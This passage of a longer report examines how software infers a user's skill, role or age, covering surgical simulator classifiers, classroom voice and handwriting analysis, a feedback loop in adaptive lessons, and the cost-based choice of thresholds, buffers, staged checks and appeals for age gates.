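| Novices | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The classifier passes about half of the intermediates and fails the rest. It is about 97% accurate on equal numbers of experienced surgeons and novices. On equal numbers of all three groups, its accuracy falls to about 81%, whether the correct result for all intermediates is "pass" or "fail".

Most people in a training programme are intermediates. In a group of 80 intermediates, 10 novices and 10 experienced surgeons, about 49 people would pass, and 39 of them would be intermediates. Raising the pass mark to about 1.10 would let only 10% of intermediates through, but 42% of the experienced surgeons would then fail.

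The intermediates who passed may have been the better operators. Three surgeons also rated videos of the operations without knowing who had performed them, and the software's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.68. This is good evidence that the score reflects quality to some degree. But the correlation covers all three groups, and the large gap between students and experienced surgeons probably accounts for much of it. The correlation could be far weaker among the intermediates alone.

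Intermediates performed more actions per operation on average (144) than either novices (117) or experienced surgeons (112). A classifier based on this count would hardly distinguish novices from experienced surgeons, but it would pick out the intermediates.

Surgeons of neighbouring ranks are hard to tell apart on other simulators too. In *Validity assessment for technical skills and stress management* (2026), Dormegny, Schaeffer and colleagues tested 47 surgeons on a simulator for cataract surgery, which removes a clouded lens from the eye. Novice eye residents averaged 32.4 points out of 72 and expert eye surgeons 50.1. In between, residents with one to four years of experience scored 38.9 and surgeons with four to seven years scored 38.0.

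### Recognising the surgeon instead of the skill

*Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much results depend on testing with unseen people. The study covered 98 real operations at Kobe University Hospital in Japan, in which 16 surgeons removed prostates with a surgical robot. The robot recorded the position of the surgeon's hands once a second. The researchers calculated 25 measures from the stage in which the surgeon joins the bladder to the urethra. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell certified instructors (proctors) from other surgeons.

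The area under the curve was 0.888 when the researchers divided the operations at random into training and test data. It fell to 0.571, where 0.5 is chance, when they tested on each surgeon's operations after training only on the other surgeons' operations.

When the data was split randomly, most surgeons had operations in both the training and the test data. One surgeon performed 16 of the 30 non-proctor operations, so a model that learned this person's habits would get about half of the non-proctor cases right. Leaving that surgeon out barely lowered the random-split score, to 0.86, so the model had probably learned several surgeons' habits.

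A simpler model did better on unseen surgeons, scoring 0.79 or 0.84 depending on the algorithm. It used only three measures: the length of the stage, how much the right hand's speed varied, and how often the left hand's speed peaked. It probably did better because a model with fewer measures is less able to memorise individual surgeons. However, the researchers seem to have picked these measures by ranking all 25 on the full set of operations, so each held-out surgeon may have influenced the choice. The score for a new surgeon could therefore be somewhat lower.

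Ueki and colleagues conclude that the method needs testing on larger outside groups before anyone uses it for training or certification. Their operations all came from one hospital, and nobody appears to have trained any of the classifiers discussed here at one hospital and tested it at another. *Sensorized Vascular High-Fidelity Physical Simulator for Robot-Assisted Surgery Training* (2026) describes a pilot at several sites, with 13 novices, 8 fellows and 9 experts. The simulator measured how far they deformed an artificial blood vessel, and the difference between the three groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0479). This difference between group averages does not show that the simulator could classify a new person correctly.

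### What the "expert" label records

The studies define an expert very differently. At McGill, an expert was a staff neurosurgeon. Ebina and colleagues required 50 laparoscopic operations, the knee study required at least 500 procedures and three years of experience, and Dormegny and colleagues required more than seven years in a specialty. In the Kobe study, a proctor had to be board certified, belong to a professional society, have done at least 40 operations as the main surgeon, have a publication or conference presentation, and have completed a seminar. Of these, the number of operations is the most closely related to skill with the robot, while the society membership and the presentation have little to do with it.

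A classifier may learn skill or anything else that correlates with the label. In the knee study, the residents were 26 to 39 years old and the surgeons 38 to 59, so age alone would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. In the multi-site pilot, 69% of novices, 88% of fellows and all the experts had trained on simulators before, so experts may have scored better partly because they were used to simulators.

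A difference between experts' and novices' scores is weak evidence that a test measures the intended skill, though researchers often treat it as proof. *Validation of educational assessments* illustrates this with an invented test that is meant to measure stitching but actually measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore students because they are better at both, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the test measures stitching. According to the same paper, 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence.

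In *Virtual reality simulation improves performance metrics in total knee arthroplasty training* (2025), residents' experience did not correlate significantly with their first performance on a knee-replacement simulator. But ratings of their ability to perform the operation closely followed how many they had done as main surgeon (a correlation of 0.88). Either the simulator missed something that residents learn in the operating theatre, or the ratings reflected experience rather than skill.

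The label can influence which measures a study keeps. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (2026) compared 12 residents with 11 experienced surgeons on a simulated wrist fracture. The surgeons did significantly better on only 9 of 32 measures, and the residents did better on one. The researchers dropped that one as irrelevant before calculating the total score. They may have been right, but dropping measures on which novices do better makes the total score agree more closely with the label.

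Shorten (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Training Physicians to Perform Technical Procedures*, raised the same problem in a commentary on Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues. Three of their four algorithms classed a medical student as a neurosurgeon. Shorten argues that if a job title is not the same as expertise, some of these apparent errors may not be errors. Research on senior surgeons consistently finds a significant minority who perform far below the average of their peers. If a classifier labelled one of them a novice, the label would be counted as an error even though it matched the surgeon's skill.

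Blinded ratings of the recording make a better label than a job title because they describe the performance itself. *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Surgical Training* (Zerrouki, Baran and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2022 study of 254 sessions that took this approach. Its neural network agreed with human evaluators 83.1% of the time on one robotic exercise and 80.8% on another. But ratings take experts' time, and raters can disagree. Patient outcomes would be a better label still, but many other things affect them. In the Kobe study, movement measures accounted for only about 7% to 11% of the variation in blood loss, and proctors and non-proctors did not differ significantly in blood loss or leaks.

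### Feedback, progress and professional status

*Validation of educational assessments* argues that researchers can validate a decision based on an instrument, but not the instrument by itself. Its example is a checklist for lumbar puncture, the collection of spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. The evidence for the checklist is good enough to decide whether a trainee may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not to certify a neurologist to work alone. A simulator score likewise needs different evidence depending on whether it is used to give advice, let a trainee move on or prove that someone is a surgeon.

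Feedback is the use that requires the least accuracy, because advice about force or bleeding is useful whether or not the program has guessed the user's rank correctly. It is also the use for which researchers have tested the Virtual Operative Assistant most directly. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* describes a randomised trial in which 46 medical students practised the tumour operation with or without the program's instruction.

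The main risk is that trainees learn to score well without operating well. Mirchi and colleagues worry that users may learn to "cheat" the program and appear skilled. Shorten adds that experts may move in ways that do nothing for safety, such as taking shortcuts, so trainees who learn to match experts on the measures that distinguish them may not become better surgeons.

Using a simulator to decide whether trainees can move on requires evidence that those who pass do better at the next stage. The Virtual Operative Assistant already makes this kind of decision when it sends a trainee back to repeat the operation, though it does not base the decision on the inferred label. In 2020, Mirchi and colleagues were planning the right kind of test, which would compare trainees in live operations after training with or without AI. Residents may also find it hard to refuse scoring that their training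 programme requires.

An estimate of skill does not prove professional status, which depends on what an authority has allowed a person to do. Ebina and colleagues call their software an "automatic skill-credential system", although it is only about 70% accurate. No simulator in regular use appears to grant or deny access based on an inferred role. Zerrouki and colleagues reviewed 18 US studies of AI in general surgery training, published up to 2024, and named limited integration into the curriculum as a common barrier.

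### Why a licence answers the status question better

A medical register lists who may practise, and a hospital login connects a user to a staff record. Either can show a user's professional status directly, without a threshold or a margin of error around it. If the record is wrong, the user can ask the organisation that keeps it to correct it. If a regulator suspends a surgeon, the register changes, but the surgeon's movements on a simulator don't.

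Inferring status from skill would also fail for many real surgeons. Dormegny and colleagues included eight experts from outside eye surgery: four vascular surgeons, three neurosurgeons and an orthopaedic surgeon. They averaged 16.8 points out of 72 on the cataract simulator, about half the score of the novice eye residents. A gate based on these scores would refuse all or most of them, although each had more than seven years of surgical experience. The samples are also too small to show whether such refusals would fall evenly on men and women.

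A login doesn't confirm who is at the controls. A surgeon can log in and then let a student take over. Movement data might help, because the Kobe results suggest that surgeons have recognisable habits. Software could compare a session with the account holder's earlier sessions and ask for a new login if they differ. This would not require guessing anyone's profession.

Performance data records how someone did one task on one day, so it can reveal things that a licence cannot, such as a senior surgeon's decline in technique, a student's unusual ability, or an expert's lack of skill in an unfamiliar operation. A hospital could use its staff login to admit only qualified eye surgeons to a cataract course, then require each of them to reach a set standard on the simulator before operating on a patient.

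## What can a virtual classroom infer about who is taking part?

A school, like a hospital, seldom needs software to guess who is using its systems. Its register gives each pupil's date of birth and year group, its staff list shows who teaches, and the login to a virtual classroom can carry both facts. Inference adds something only where the record is missing or belongs to someone else:

- A guest joins without an entry in the register.
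- Several pupils share a device that stays logged in to one account.
- Someone borrows another person's login.
- The platform is open to the public and has no register.

Even then, it is often easier for a teacher to ask a guest's age. If a login may be borrowed, the teacher needs to know whether the account holder is present, and an age estimate cannot show that when the borrower is a classmate of the same age.

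Open platforms have the most to gain from inferring a user's age. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that uses only the conversation, without account details, a face or device data. It first decides whether the conversation calls for an age judgement. If so, it classifies the speaker as a minor or an adult and returns a confidence score and evidence from the conversation.

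### Telling teacher from pupil by voice

The 99.3% accuracy in *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* depends on a class list for which the school had already recorded each person's role. The researchers used recordings of eight maths classes, each with a different teacher. Teachers and consenting pupils had read a text aloud at the start of the school year, and the software compared each utterance with these voice samples. The researchers also gave a language model the transcript and everyone's names, so that it could use clues such as a teacher calling on a pupil by name to work out who was speaking. The software then matched each utterance to a person on the class list.

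The researchers tested the software on classes left out of training, so it should work in new classes that can supply a list and voice samples. But they scored only 2,801 of the 3,999 utterances, leaving out group answers, crosstalk and voices they could not match to anyone on the list. A guest's voice would fall into that last group. The software also named the right pupil only 50.3% of the time, so it would be a poor way to tell which of several pupils was using a shared device.

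The task is much harder without a list or voice samples. Wang, Dudy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Speaker Diarization for the Classroom*, used recordings from preschool classes with children of about four. They took two clips of a teacher and one of a child, and counted how often the software rated the two teacher clips as more alike than a teacher clip and the child's. Guessing would be right half the time. The software was right 69.17% of the time when the teacher clips were recorded close in time to the child's, but only 59.65% when they came from any point in the session, probably because background noise changes during a lesson.

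The software in *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* identifies the teacher's voice by relying on the fact that teachers usually talk most. It cuts the speech into 1.25-second pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers describing the voice, and groups similar pieces. It compares each group with the average voice of the whole lesson. People who talk more have more influence on that average, so a group close to it probably belongs to the teacher.

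The researchers tested this on 292 recordings from 63 teachers, always testing the software on a teacher whose recordings had not been used to train it. The F1 score for recognising teachers' speech was 0.81 on English-language lessons and 0.87 on German ones. Software trained on one language did equally well on the other, which is unusually good evidence that a classroom method works in unfamiliar schools.

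The scores are less impressive than they look. The published error rates imply that teachers produced about two-thirds of the scored speech, so a program that labelled every voice "teacher" would have an F1 score of about 0.80 on the English lessons and 0.81 on the German ones. The software clearly beat that program in German but not in English. In the English lessons, it recognised only 46% of the speech that the transcripts attributed to pupils.

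Some of these apparent errors were mistakes in the transcripts. A listener who had seen neither the transcripts nor the software's labels checked about 5,000 clips. Where the software had labelled speech "teacher" and the transcript had labelled it "pupil", 63% of the speech was the teacher's. Correcting for this raises the software's overall F1 score from 0.84 to as much as 0.94. But it also raises the score of a program that always labels speech "teacher", so the software's advantage over that program grows by less than its own score does.

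The 20% of recordings on which the software was least confident included 85% of those with an F1 score below 0.70, so a school could catch many of the failures by having a person check these recordings. F1 scores also tended to be lower when the software attributed less of the speech to the teacher, so seminars and group work are probably harder for it than lectures.

### Estimating school grade from writing

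Iste, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Grade, Gender, and Academic Performance of Children and Teenagers*, tried to estimate which school grade a pupil is in from how they write on a tablet. They studied Japanese pupils in nine grades, roughly ages 6 to 15, with about 50 pupils in each. The tablet recorded the pen's position, pressure and tilt 480 times a second. Each pupil had completed about 110 Japanese-language exercises, which the researchers condensed into one set of averages per pupil. No pupil was in both the training and the test data.

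Average pen speed, pressure and tilt separated elementary from junior high school, but did little to separate the grades within each. The best results came from a model that breaks each pen stroke into overlapping bursts of speed. As children learn to write, their strokes become smoother and fit the model better. With features from this model, the software could distinguish grades 1 to 6 to some extent, but did poorly on grades 7 to 9. Iste and colleagues suggest that pupils in the same grade may differ as much as pupils in neighbouring grades.

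The software may also have inferred pupils' grades partly from the exercises. Pupils answered exercises set for their own grade, and a first-grader's worksheet calls for simpler characters than a ninth-grader's. A fairer test would give every pupil the same text to copy.

Pupils' writing is another clue. Weiss and Meurers (2019), in *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Accuracy in Academic Language Development of German*, built models that identify a pupil's grade from German texts. The models depended more on the accuracy of the writing for the early years and more on its complexity for secondary school.

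Software that estimates age from writing mistakes could misjudge a pupil who is writing in a second language, whose mistakes may resemble those of a younger native speaker. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o classified pupils' first-language background from their essays with 75% to 87% accuracy, excluding cases where it answered "uncertain". On some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

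Typing records can vary with the school as well as the pupil. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* examines 8,576 writing sessions at two US middle schools for differences by grade and by school. If schools teach or schedule writing differently, a grade classifier trained at one may assign pupils at another to the wrong grade.

### Reading confusion from movement

Wen and Miller (2025), in *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, tested whether a headset's motion data could show if a pupil is following the lesson. They asked 24 university students and graduates, aged 20 to 28, to answer 30 questions in virtual reality, some of them deliberately confusing. Participants then watched their own recordings and marked when they had been reading, confused, hesitating or ready to answer. To measure how well a person can recognise these states,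 most participants also judged clips of another participant with the question hidden.

Several kinds of classifier then predicted the states from two-second stretches of head and hand movement. The table gives F1 scores for the best one, a neural network called ResNet.

| State | Human raters | ResNet, person in training data | ResNet, unseen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.839 | 0.651 | 0.515 |
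| Confusion | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| Hesitation | 0.543 | 0.659 | 0.383 |
| Readiness | 0.099 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.426 | 0.307 |

The network matched the human raters only when it had trained on the first 70% of the same person's session. The human average is also a low standard. Much of that average comes from reading, and raters could guess that a clip began with reading because every clip started when a question appeared.

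The network was no better than chance at detecting confusion in new people, though this is the state a teacher would most want to know about. Participants were confused in only 17% of the moments it labelled confused and, judging from the published results, about a fifth of the time overall. Another classifier never detected readiness in new people, yet was 92% accurate because people were seldom ready.

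No children took part, and all the recordings come from one laboratory. A pupil who pauses may be thinking, confused by the question or looking for the right button. Wen and Miller propose using such inferences to offer timely help, where a mistake does little harm. Schools in the European Union also face legal limits on software that infers emotions.

### How an easy lesson confirms a wrong guess

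Suppose a 13-year-old who has never worn a headset joins a virtual science lesson as a guest. The pupil reaches slowly for objects and pauses before each step. The software, which has no date of birth for the pupil, classifies the pupil as a nine-year-old and opens an easier version of the lesson with short texts, simple questions and slow narration.

The easier version then produces data that fit a nine-year-old:

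1. The pupil can't continue until the narration ends, and so finishes each task as slowly as a nine-year-old.
2. The questions ask for one-word answers, so the pupil's writing looks simple.
3. The pupil gets bored, stops paying attention and makes a careless mistake.
4. The lesson has no hard questions, so the pupil never gets the chance to answer one.

This effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of 13-year-olds and 85% of nine-year-olds get an easy question right. Each correct answer should multiply the odds that the pupil is 13 rather than nine by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so ten in a row about triple the odds. But 5% of 13-year-olds and 15% of nine-year-olds get the question wrong, so a single mistake divides the odds by three and cancels the ten correct answers.

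Suppose that 70% of 13-year-olds and 20% of nine-year-olds can answer a harder question. One correct answer would multiply the odds that the pupil is 13 rather than nine by 3.5, a larger change than ten easy questions would produce. The software could correct its mistake with one hard question, but it has removed the hard questions from the lesson because of its first guess.

A pupil's pace can make the software's age estimate worse. If the software treats a slow finish as twice as likely from a nine-year-old as from a 13-year-old, it will halve its odds that the pupil is 13 after each slow task, even though its own narration set the pace. If the operator later retrains the software on sessions labelled with its own estimates, the next slow 13-year-old is more likely to get the same lesson. A pupil who stays on the easier course for a year will have learned less than their classmates, so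 a test of their knowledge may also make them seem younger.

Something similar can happen when software estimates skill instead of age. *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) describes a system based on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each answer, an Elo system changes its estimate according to how surprising the answer was, so a correct answer to an easy question barely changes it. In a trial on a database course, teaching staff noticed that students became discouraged because their estimated knowledge hardly moved even when they answered correctly. This observation does not show whether the questions were too easy.

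A low age estimate can also hide why a learner is answering poorly. According to *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning Closing the Diagnostic Pedagogical Loop* (2025), a system that ignores attention may keep presenting questions while the learner loses interest, and one that ignores frustration may mistake persistence for resilience. The paper proposes that teachers' expertise should guide how the system uses its evidence. In the example, a teacher who saw the age estimate could correct it at once.

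Adapting lessons can work well without guessing pupils' ages. *E-Gotsky* (2019) describes a fractions course, used in eight schools, that chose exercises according to each pupil's estimated ability to learn from them. It saved pupils 17% of their time, with similar learning outcomes. The system also showed pupils how many exercises they had skipped. Many took this as praise, and they began to think longer and guess less. Because the system based its estimates on pupils' work on fractions, it would not have treated slowness with a headset as a sign of youth.

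A school with a register can avoid the original mistake by starting each pupil at the level for their year group. The register doesn't show who is ahead or behind, so the software still needs to give pupils easier and harder questions occasionally.

### A pupil with the teacher's controls

No classroom system in use appears to turn features on or off based on a user's inferred age or role. The researchers who separated teachers' speech from pupils' mainly wanted to give teachers feedback and study how lessons work. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* advises against using its results for high-stakes decisions about teachers or students.

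Suppose software gave the teacher's controls to whoever it classified as the teacher, and a pupil giving a long presentation received them. The pupil might be able to mute classmates, remove them from the room or see their marks. The class would probably notice within minutes and the teacher could take the controls back, but the pupil might already have seen the marks. By contrast, a pupil wrongly given an easy lesson harms nobody else and loses little on the first day, but it may be months before anyone notices the mistake.

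A gate on the teacher's controls would also need to be far more accurate than talk-time feedback. Even with 99.3% accuracy, software that judged each utterance separately would make two or three mistakes in a lesson of 350 utterances. These would barely affect an estimate of the teacher's talk time, but each one could give a pupil access to the controls. Averaging over the lesson would remove most of these errors, but a substitute teacher would have to wait for access at the start.

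A staff login gives the teacher the controls immediately, and a colleague can give them to a named substitute. If pupils might use the teacher's login, the school can add a second login step, such as a code sent to the teacher's phone.

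## What do errors cost, and how accurate must a gate be?

Giving a pupil a lesson that is too easy and giving a pupil the teacher's controls are both classification errors, but they harm different people by different amounts. An error rate alone therefore cannot show whether a gate is good enough. The operator also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does and how many children and adults will use the gate.

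### Who pays for each mistake

| Gate | Who pays for a false admission | Who pays for a false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Adults-only chat in a game | The child, who may meet adult strangers, and the child's parents | The adult, and friends who wanted to talk to them |
| Children's chat in a game | Every child in the chat, if the adult means harm | The child, who loses contact with friends |
| Next stage of a surgical course | Patients, if nobody notices the lack of skill in time | The trainee, who repeats work, and the hospital, which loses simulator time |
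| Teacher's controls in a virtual classroom | Classmates whose marks or microphones the pupil can reach | The whole class, which waits for the teacher to get in |

The company that sets the threshold suffers few of these consequences itself, though it does notice lost customers. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), many pornography sites lost much of their traffic after introducing age checks, while some sites without checks gained visitors. Harm to a child falls on the family, and it costs the company money only if a regulator or court steps in, as Nevada did with Roblox. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to admit too many children.

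### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a user is an adult, m the cost of admitting a minor and a the cost of refusing an adult. Admitting the user is a mistake if they are a minor, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × m. Refusing is a mistake if they are an adult, so its expected cost is p × a. Admitting is cheaper when (1 − p) × m is less than p × a, which means that

p > m / (m + a)

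If admitting a minor is as bad as turning away an adult, the threshold for admitting a user is a 50% probability that they are an adult. If admitting a minor is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Only this ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to measure how bad each error is on its own.

The same rule applies to other decisions with two possible errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers. It sets the cost of one error at 1 and the cost of the other at β, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + β), and reports results for seven values of β from 0.1 to 9. Operators of age gates could also report results for several cost ratios, since people will disagree about the right one.

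The rule also shows what cost ratio a given threshold implies. The ratio is p/(1 − p), so the three thresholds in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* translate as follows:

- 0.775 treats admitting a minor as about 3.4 times as costly as refusing an adult.
- 0.923 treats it as 12 times as costly.
- 0.960 treats it as 24 times as costly.

The researchers chose their thresholds by balancing error rates, without estimating the consequences of each kind of error. An operator who adopts one of these thresholds also accepts the relative weight it gives to each kind of error, perhaps unknowingly.

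A single value of m is a simplification, because a 12-year-old in an adult chat is usually at greater risk than a 17-year-old. Suppose that refusing an adult costs 1, admitting a 17-year-old costs 2 and admitting a 12-year-old costs 40. Two users each have an 85% chance of being an adult. For the first user, the other 15% is the chance of being 17, and for the second it is the chance of being 12. Refusing either user has an expected cost of 0.85. Admitting the first has an expected cost of 0.3 and admitting the second 6, so the gate should admit the first and refuse the second. If the system outputs only "85% adult", the gate has to treat both users the same way.

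### Ten thousand users at three thresholds

In a hypothetical virtual world with 10,000 users, 2,000 of them minors, a hand-image gate with the study's error rates would misclassify about 270 minors at its lowest threshold. This estimate uses an error rate of 13.4%, the average across the minors' age bands, weighted by the number of people in each. The study tested its model on 29 minors and 37 adults.

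The next table gives the results for all three thresholds. The last three columns give weighted totals of the errors, with each refused adult counted as 1 and each admitted minor as 3.4, 12 or 24.

| Threshold | Minors admitted | Adults refused | Cost at 3.4 to 1 | Cost at 12 to 1 | Cost at 24 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.775 | 270 | 2,080 | 3,000 | 5,310 | 8,540 |
| 0.923 | 58 | 4,160 | 4,360 | 4,860 | 5,550 |
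| 0.960 | 0 | 5,040 | 5,040 | 5,040 | 5,040 |

The best of the three thresholds depends on how much worse it is to admit a minor than to refuse an adult. Moving from the lowest threshold to the middle one keeps out about 210 more minors and refuses 2,080 more adults, or about ten adults for each minor. Moving from the middle to the highest refuses about 15 more adults for each additional minor kept out. The lowest threshold is therefore best if admitting one minor is less bad than refusing about ten adults, the highest is best if it is worse than refusing about 15, and the middle one is best in between.

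These figures are much less certain than they look in the table. As calculated earlier, the true rate for the zero in the last row could be about 10%, which here means almost 200 children. At 24 to 1, they would nearly double the cost of the strictest gate. The difference between 4,860 and 5,040 in the 12-to-1 column is also far too small to confirm with a test of 66 people.

The results also depend on the users' ages. If all the adults were between 18 and 24, the gate would refuse about 6,500 of the 8,000 at the middle threshold, instead of 4,160.

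### When the share of children changes

Suppose instead that 6,000 of the 10,000 users are minors, as might happen in a game that appeals mainly to children. With the same error rates, the three thresholds admit about 810, 170 and 0 minors and refuse 1,040, 2,080 and 2,520 adults. The middle threshold was the best choice for the first crowd. If admitting one minor is as bad as refusing 12 adults, its errors are now as bad as refusing about 4,170 adults. Closing the room to everyone would be better, because it would refuse 4,000 adults and admit no minors.

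The cost ratio has not changed, but the meaning of the score has. A model learns how common adults are from its training data, and its probabilities are right only for a crowd with a similar mix. To correct a score for a new crowd, convert it to odds, p/(1 − p), and then calculate:

adjusted odds = score odds × (adults per minor among the users) / (adults per minor in training)

The hand-image researchers gave rare ages more weight in training. If the weighting made every age from 10 to 67 count equally, the model in effect trained on 6.25 adults per minor, because 8 of the 58 ages were under 18. A score of 0.923 means odds of 12 to 1 that the user is an adult. In the first crowd, with four adults per minor, the adjusted odds are about 7.7 to 1, or an 88% chance that the user is an adult. In the second crowd, with two adults for every three minors, the chance is only 56%. Meeting the 12-to-1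 rule there would require a score of about 0.991.

This correction works only if the original scores are accurate. According to the hand-image study, the model's uncertainty estimates still need checking for ages 15 to 21, where they matter most.

The operator also needs to know what share of its users are minors. Typed birthdays are a poor guide, but the gate's pass rate can be used to estimate the share. If the middle threshold admits 48% of adults and 2.9% of minors, and 30% of all users pass, then about 40% of the users are minors, provided that the error rates are the same for these users. An operator cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether a gate is accurate. At the services Ofcom analysed, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check passed as adults, but the share varied widely between types of service, partly because different people use them.

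### Checking the same person again

A headset can repeat a hand check many times. Each repeat gives a minor another chance to get in if the operator requires only one pass, but it raises the risk of refusing an adult if the operator shuts people out after one failure.

The hand model's estimates for the same person varied by about 2.9 years from one photograph to the next. If the estimates follow a bell curve and a gate admits anyone who looks 28 or older, a minor whose hands look 24 on average has about an 8% chance of passing on one attempt and a 58% chance of passing at least once in ten. A minor whose hands look 17 on average has less than a 0.1% chance even after ten attempts, so retries mostly help people whose estimates are already close to the limit. An adult whose hands look 32 on average would have a 58% chance of being refused at least once in ten sessions.

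Averaging the scores before deciding avoids both problems. Gharib and colleagues, who estimate age from the motion of a phone, average the probabilities from two separate observations and then apply the threshold. Wrong decisions had a margin close to 0.05 at every age limit they tried, while correct decisions had larger margins, which fell from an average of 0.225 at a limit of 14 to 0.138 at 21. A second observation can easily reverse a wrong decision this close to the threshold, but at higher limits it can also reverse more of the correct ones.

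UK rules do not fix how often a service must check users' ages. According to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*, an Ofcom official said that providers are responsible for deciding this. Ofcom found that checks peaked in August 2025, soon after the duty to protect children took effect, and then declined. It thinks this is probably because many services keep the result of a user's first check. That spares users repeated checks, but a wrong result also stays on the account.

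### Buffer ages

NIST's Challenge 25 test, which passes only people who look at least 25, shares its name with a campaign in British shops. Wiggin's *Age assurance Ofcom publishes guidance* uses this campaign to explain what Ofcom expects of age estimation. The software compares the estimate with a "challenge age" set above the legal limit to leave a buffer for errors.

A buffer is another way of setting the probability threshold. If σ is the typical size of the estimator's errors, as a standard deviation in years, then

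buffer = σ × Φ⁻¹(m / (m + a))

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve below which the stated share lies. At 12 to 1, this comes to about 1.43 × σ. The hand model, with σ of about 7.2 years, needs a buffer of about ten years. The face model for national ID systems, whose mean error around age 18 was 2.07 years, has σ of about 2.6 and needs a buffer of less than four.

A fixed buffer therefore implies a different weighting of the two errors for each estimator. With the ID model, Challenge 25's seven-year buffer would imply that admitting a minor is almost 300 times as bad as refusing an adult. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years from NIST's tests, and at that level the same buffer implies a ratio of only about 28 to 1. Both ratios assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is a weak assumption for rare, large errors. In one extreme example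 from *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, the model estimated that a person recorded as 16 was 75.5, though the recorded age may be wrong.

That paper also shows that average error is a poor guide to how well a gate works. A model with a mean error of 2.94 years wrongly refused 21.4% of eligible people at an age limit of 60. With a tolerance band, which accepts people whose estimated age narrowly misses the limit, it still refused 11.0%. The paper recommends setting the band's width using different people from those in the final test, because a band fitted to the test results will look better than it is.

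A fixed buffer is easy to explain, but it treats all estimates as equally reliable. The hand system widens the buffer when the model is less certain. This better reflects the consequences of errors, but an operator may struggle to justify it to a user who is refused while someone who looks the same age gets in.

### When a guess only leads to a firmer check

Most adults whom a buffer turns away need some other way in. In a staged check, software makes the first guess, and anyone it does not admit can use a stronger method, such as an identity document. Such a gate admits this share of minors:

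r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

where r₁ is the false admission rate of the first stage and r₂ that of the second.

In the crowd with 2,000 minors, the middle threshold would send 4,160 adults and about 1,940 minors to the document check. If 90% of the adults complete it and 1% of the minors pass with someone else's document, about 420 adults remain shut out and about 19 more minors get in, bringing the number of minors admitted to 77. If admitting one minor counts as much as shutting out 12 adults, and finding and uploading a document counts as one-twentieth of being shut out, the total cost is about 1,530, compared with 4,860 without the document check.

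The second stage also changes which threshold is best for the first. An adult the software fails to recognise now usually loses a few minutes rather than access, so a false refusal does much less harm and the threshold should rise. On the same assumptions, the highest threshold has an error cost of about 970, well below that of the middle one. But most adults would then have to show a document, though a more accurate estimator would spare many of them.

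The document check remains a barrier for people without documents. The UK plans to ban under-16s from certain social media, probably from spring 2027. According to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), all four methods that Ofcom considers reliable enough at that age use photo ID, either as the method itself or as the fallback, and about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. If an age estimate wrongly put them under 16, they would lose access until they obtained a document.

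Some services use staging the other way round, by admitting users on their stated age and checking only those who arouse suspicion. Ofcom found four social media services that infer age from behaviour and may ask for a face scan, document, credit card or email check in cases such as these:

- The system has low confidence in the user's age.
- The user tries to open age-restricted content.
- The user's behaviour does not fit their stated or inferred age.
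- The user tries to change the age settings on the account.

With this design, few adults need to prove their age, but a child whose behaviour raises no suspicion never reaches the firmer check. The false admission rate therefore depends mainly on the weaker method. Ofcom expects services to protect every user not yet found to be an adult, including those who entered an adult's date of birth. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts inference for finding under-13s who have got past a robust check, if the service can show that the inference is effective and proportionate.

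### What an appeal demands

An appeal can reduce the harm from an error by correcting it sooner. In practice, appeals are often inadequate or unavailable. Of the 32 services in Ofcom's sample, some had customer support or human reviewers for appeals, some let users try a different method, and some only let them repeat the method that had failed. Many had no appeal process, and only six gave Ofcom data on how many appeals had succeeded. Academic researchers also give this problem little attention. Ma and colleagues found that publications rarely identify who is responsible when a child is wrongly excluded.

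Repeating the same method helps as little here as repeating a face check does on Roblox. With the figures above, a 30-year-old whose hands look 20 on average would pass a gate set at 28 about once in 350 tries.

Human review takes a lot of staff time. If all 4,160 adults refused at the middle threshold appealed, and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewers would need almost 700 hours. A service can reduce this work by offering an automatic document check first and keeping reviewers for people who cannot use it.

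Users who appeal may also have to hand over more data, such as a face scan or passport, even if the system classified them in the background from their playing habits. Those who consider this too intrusive will probably accept the restrictions, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

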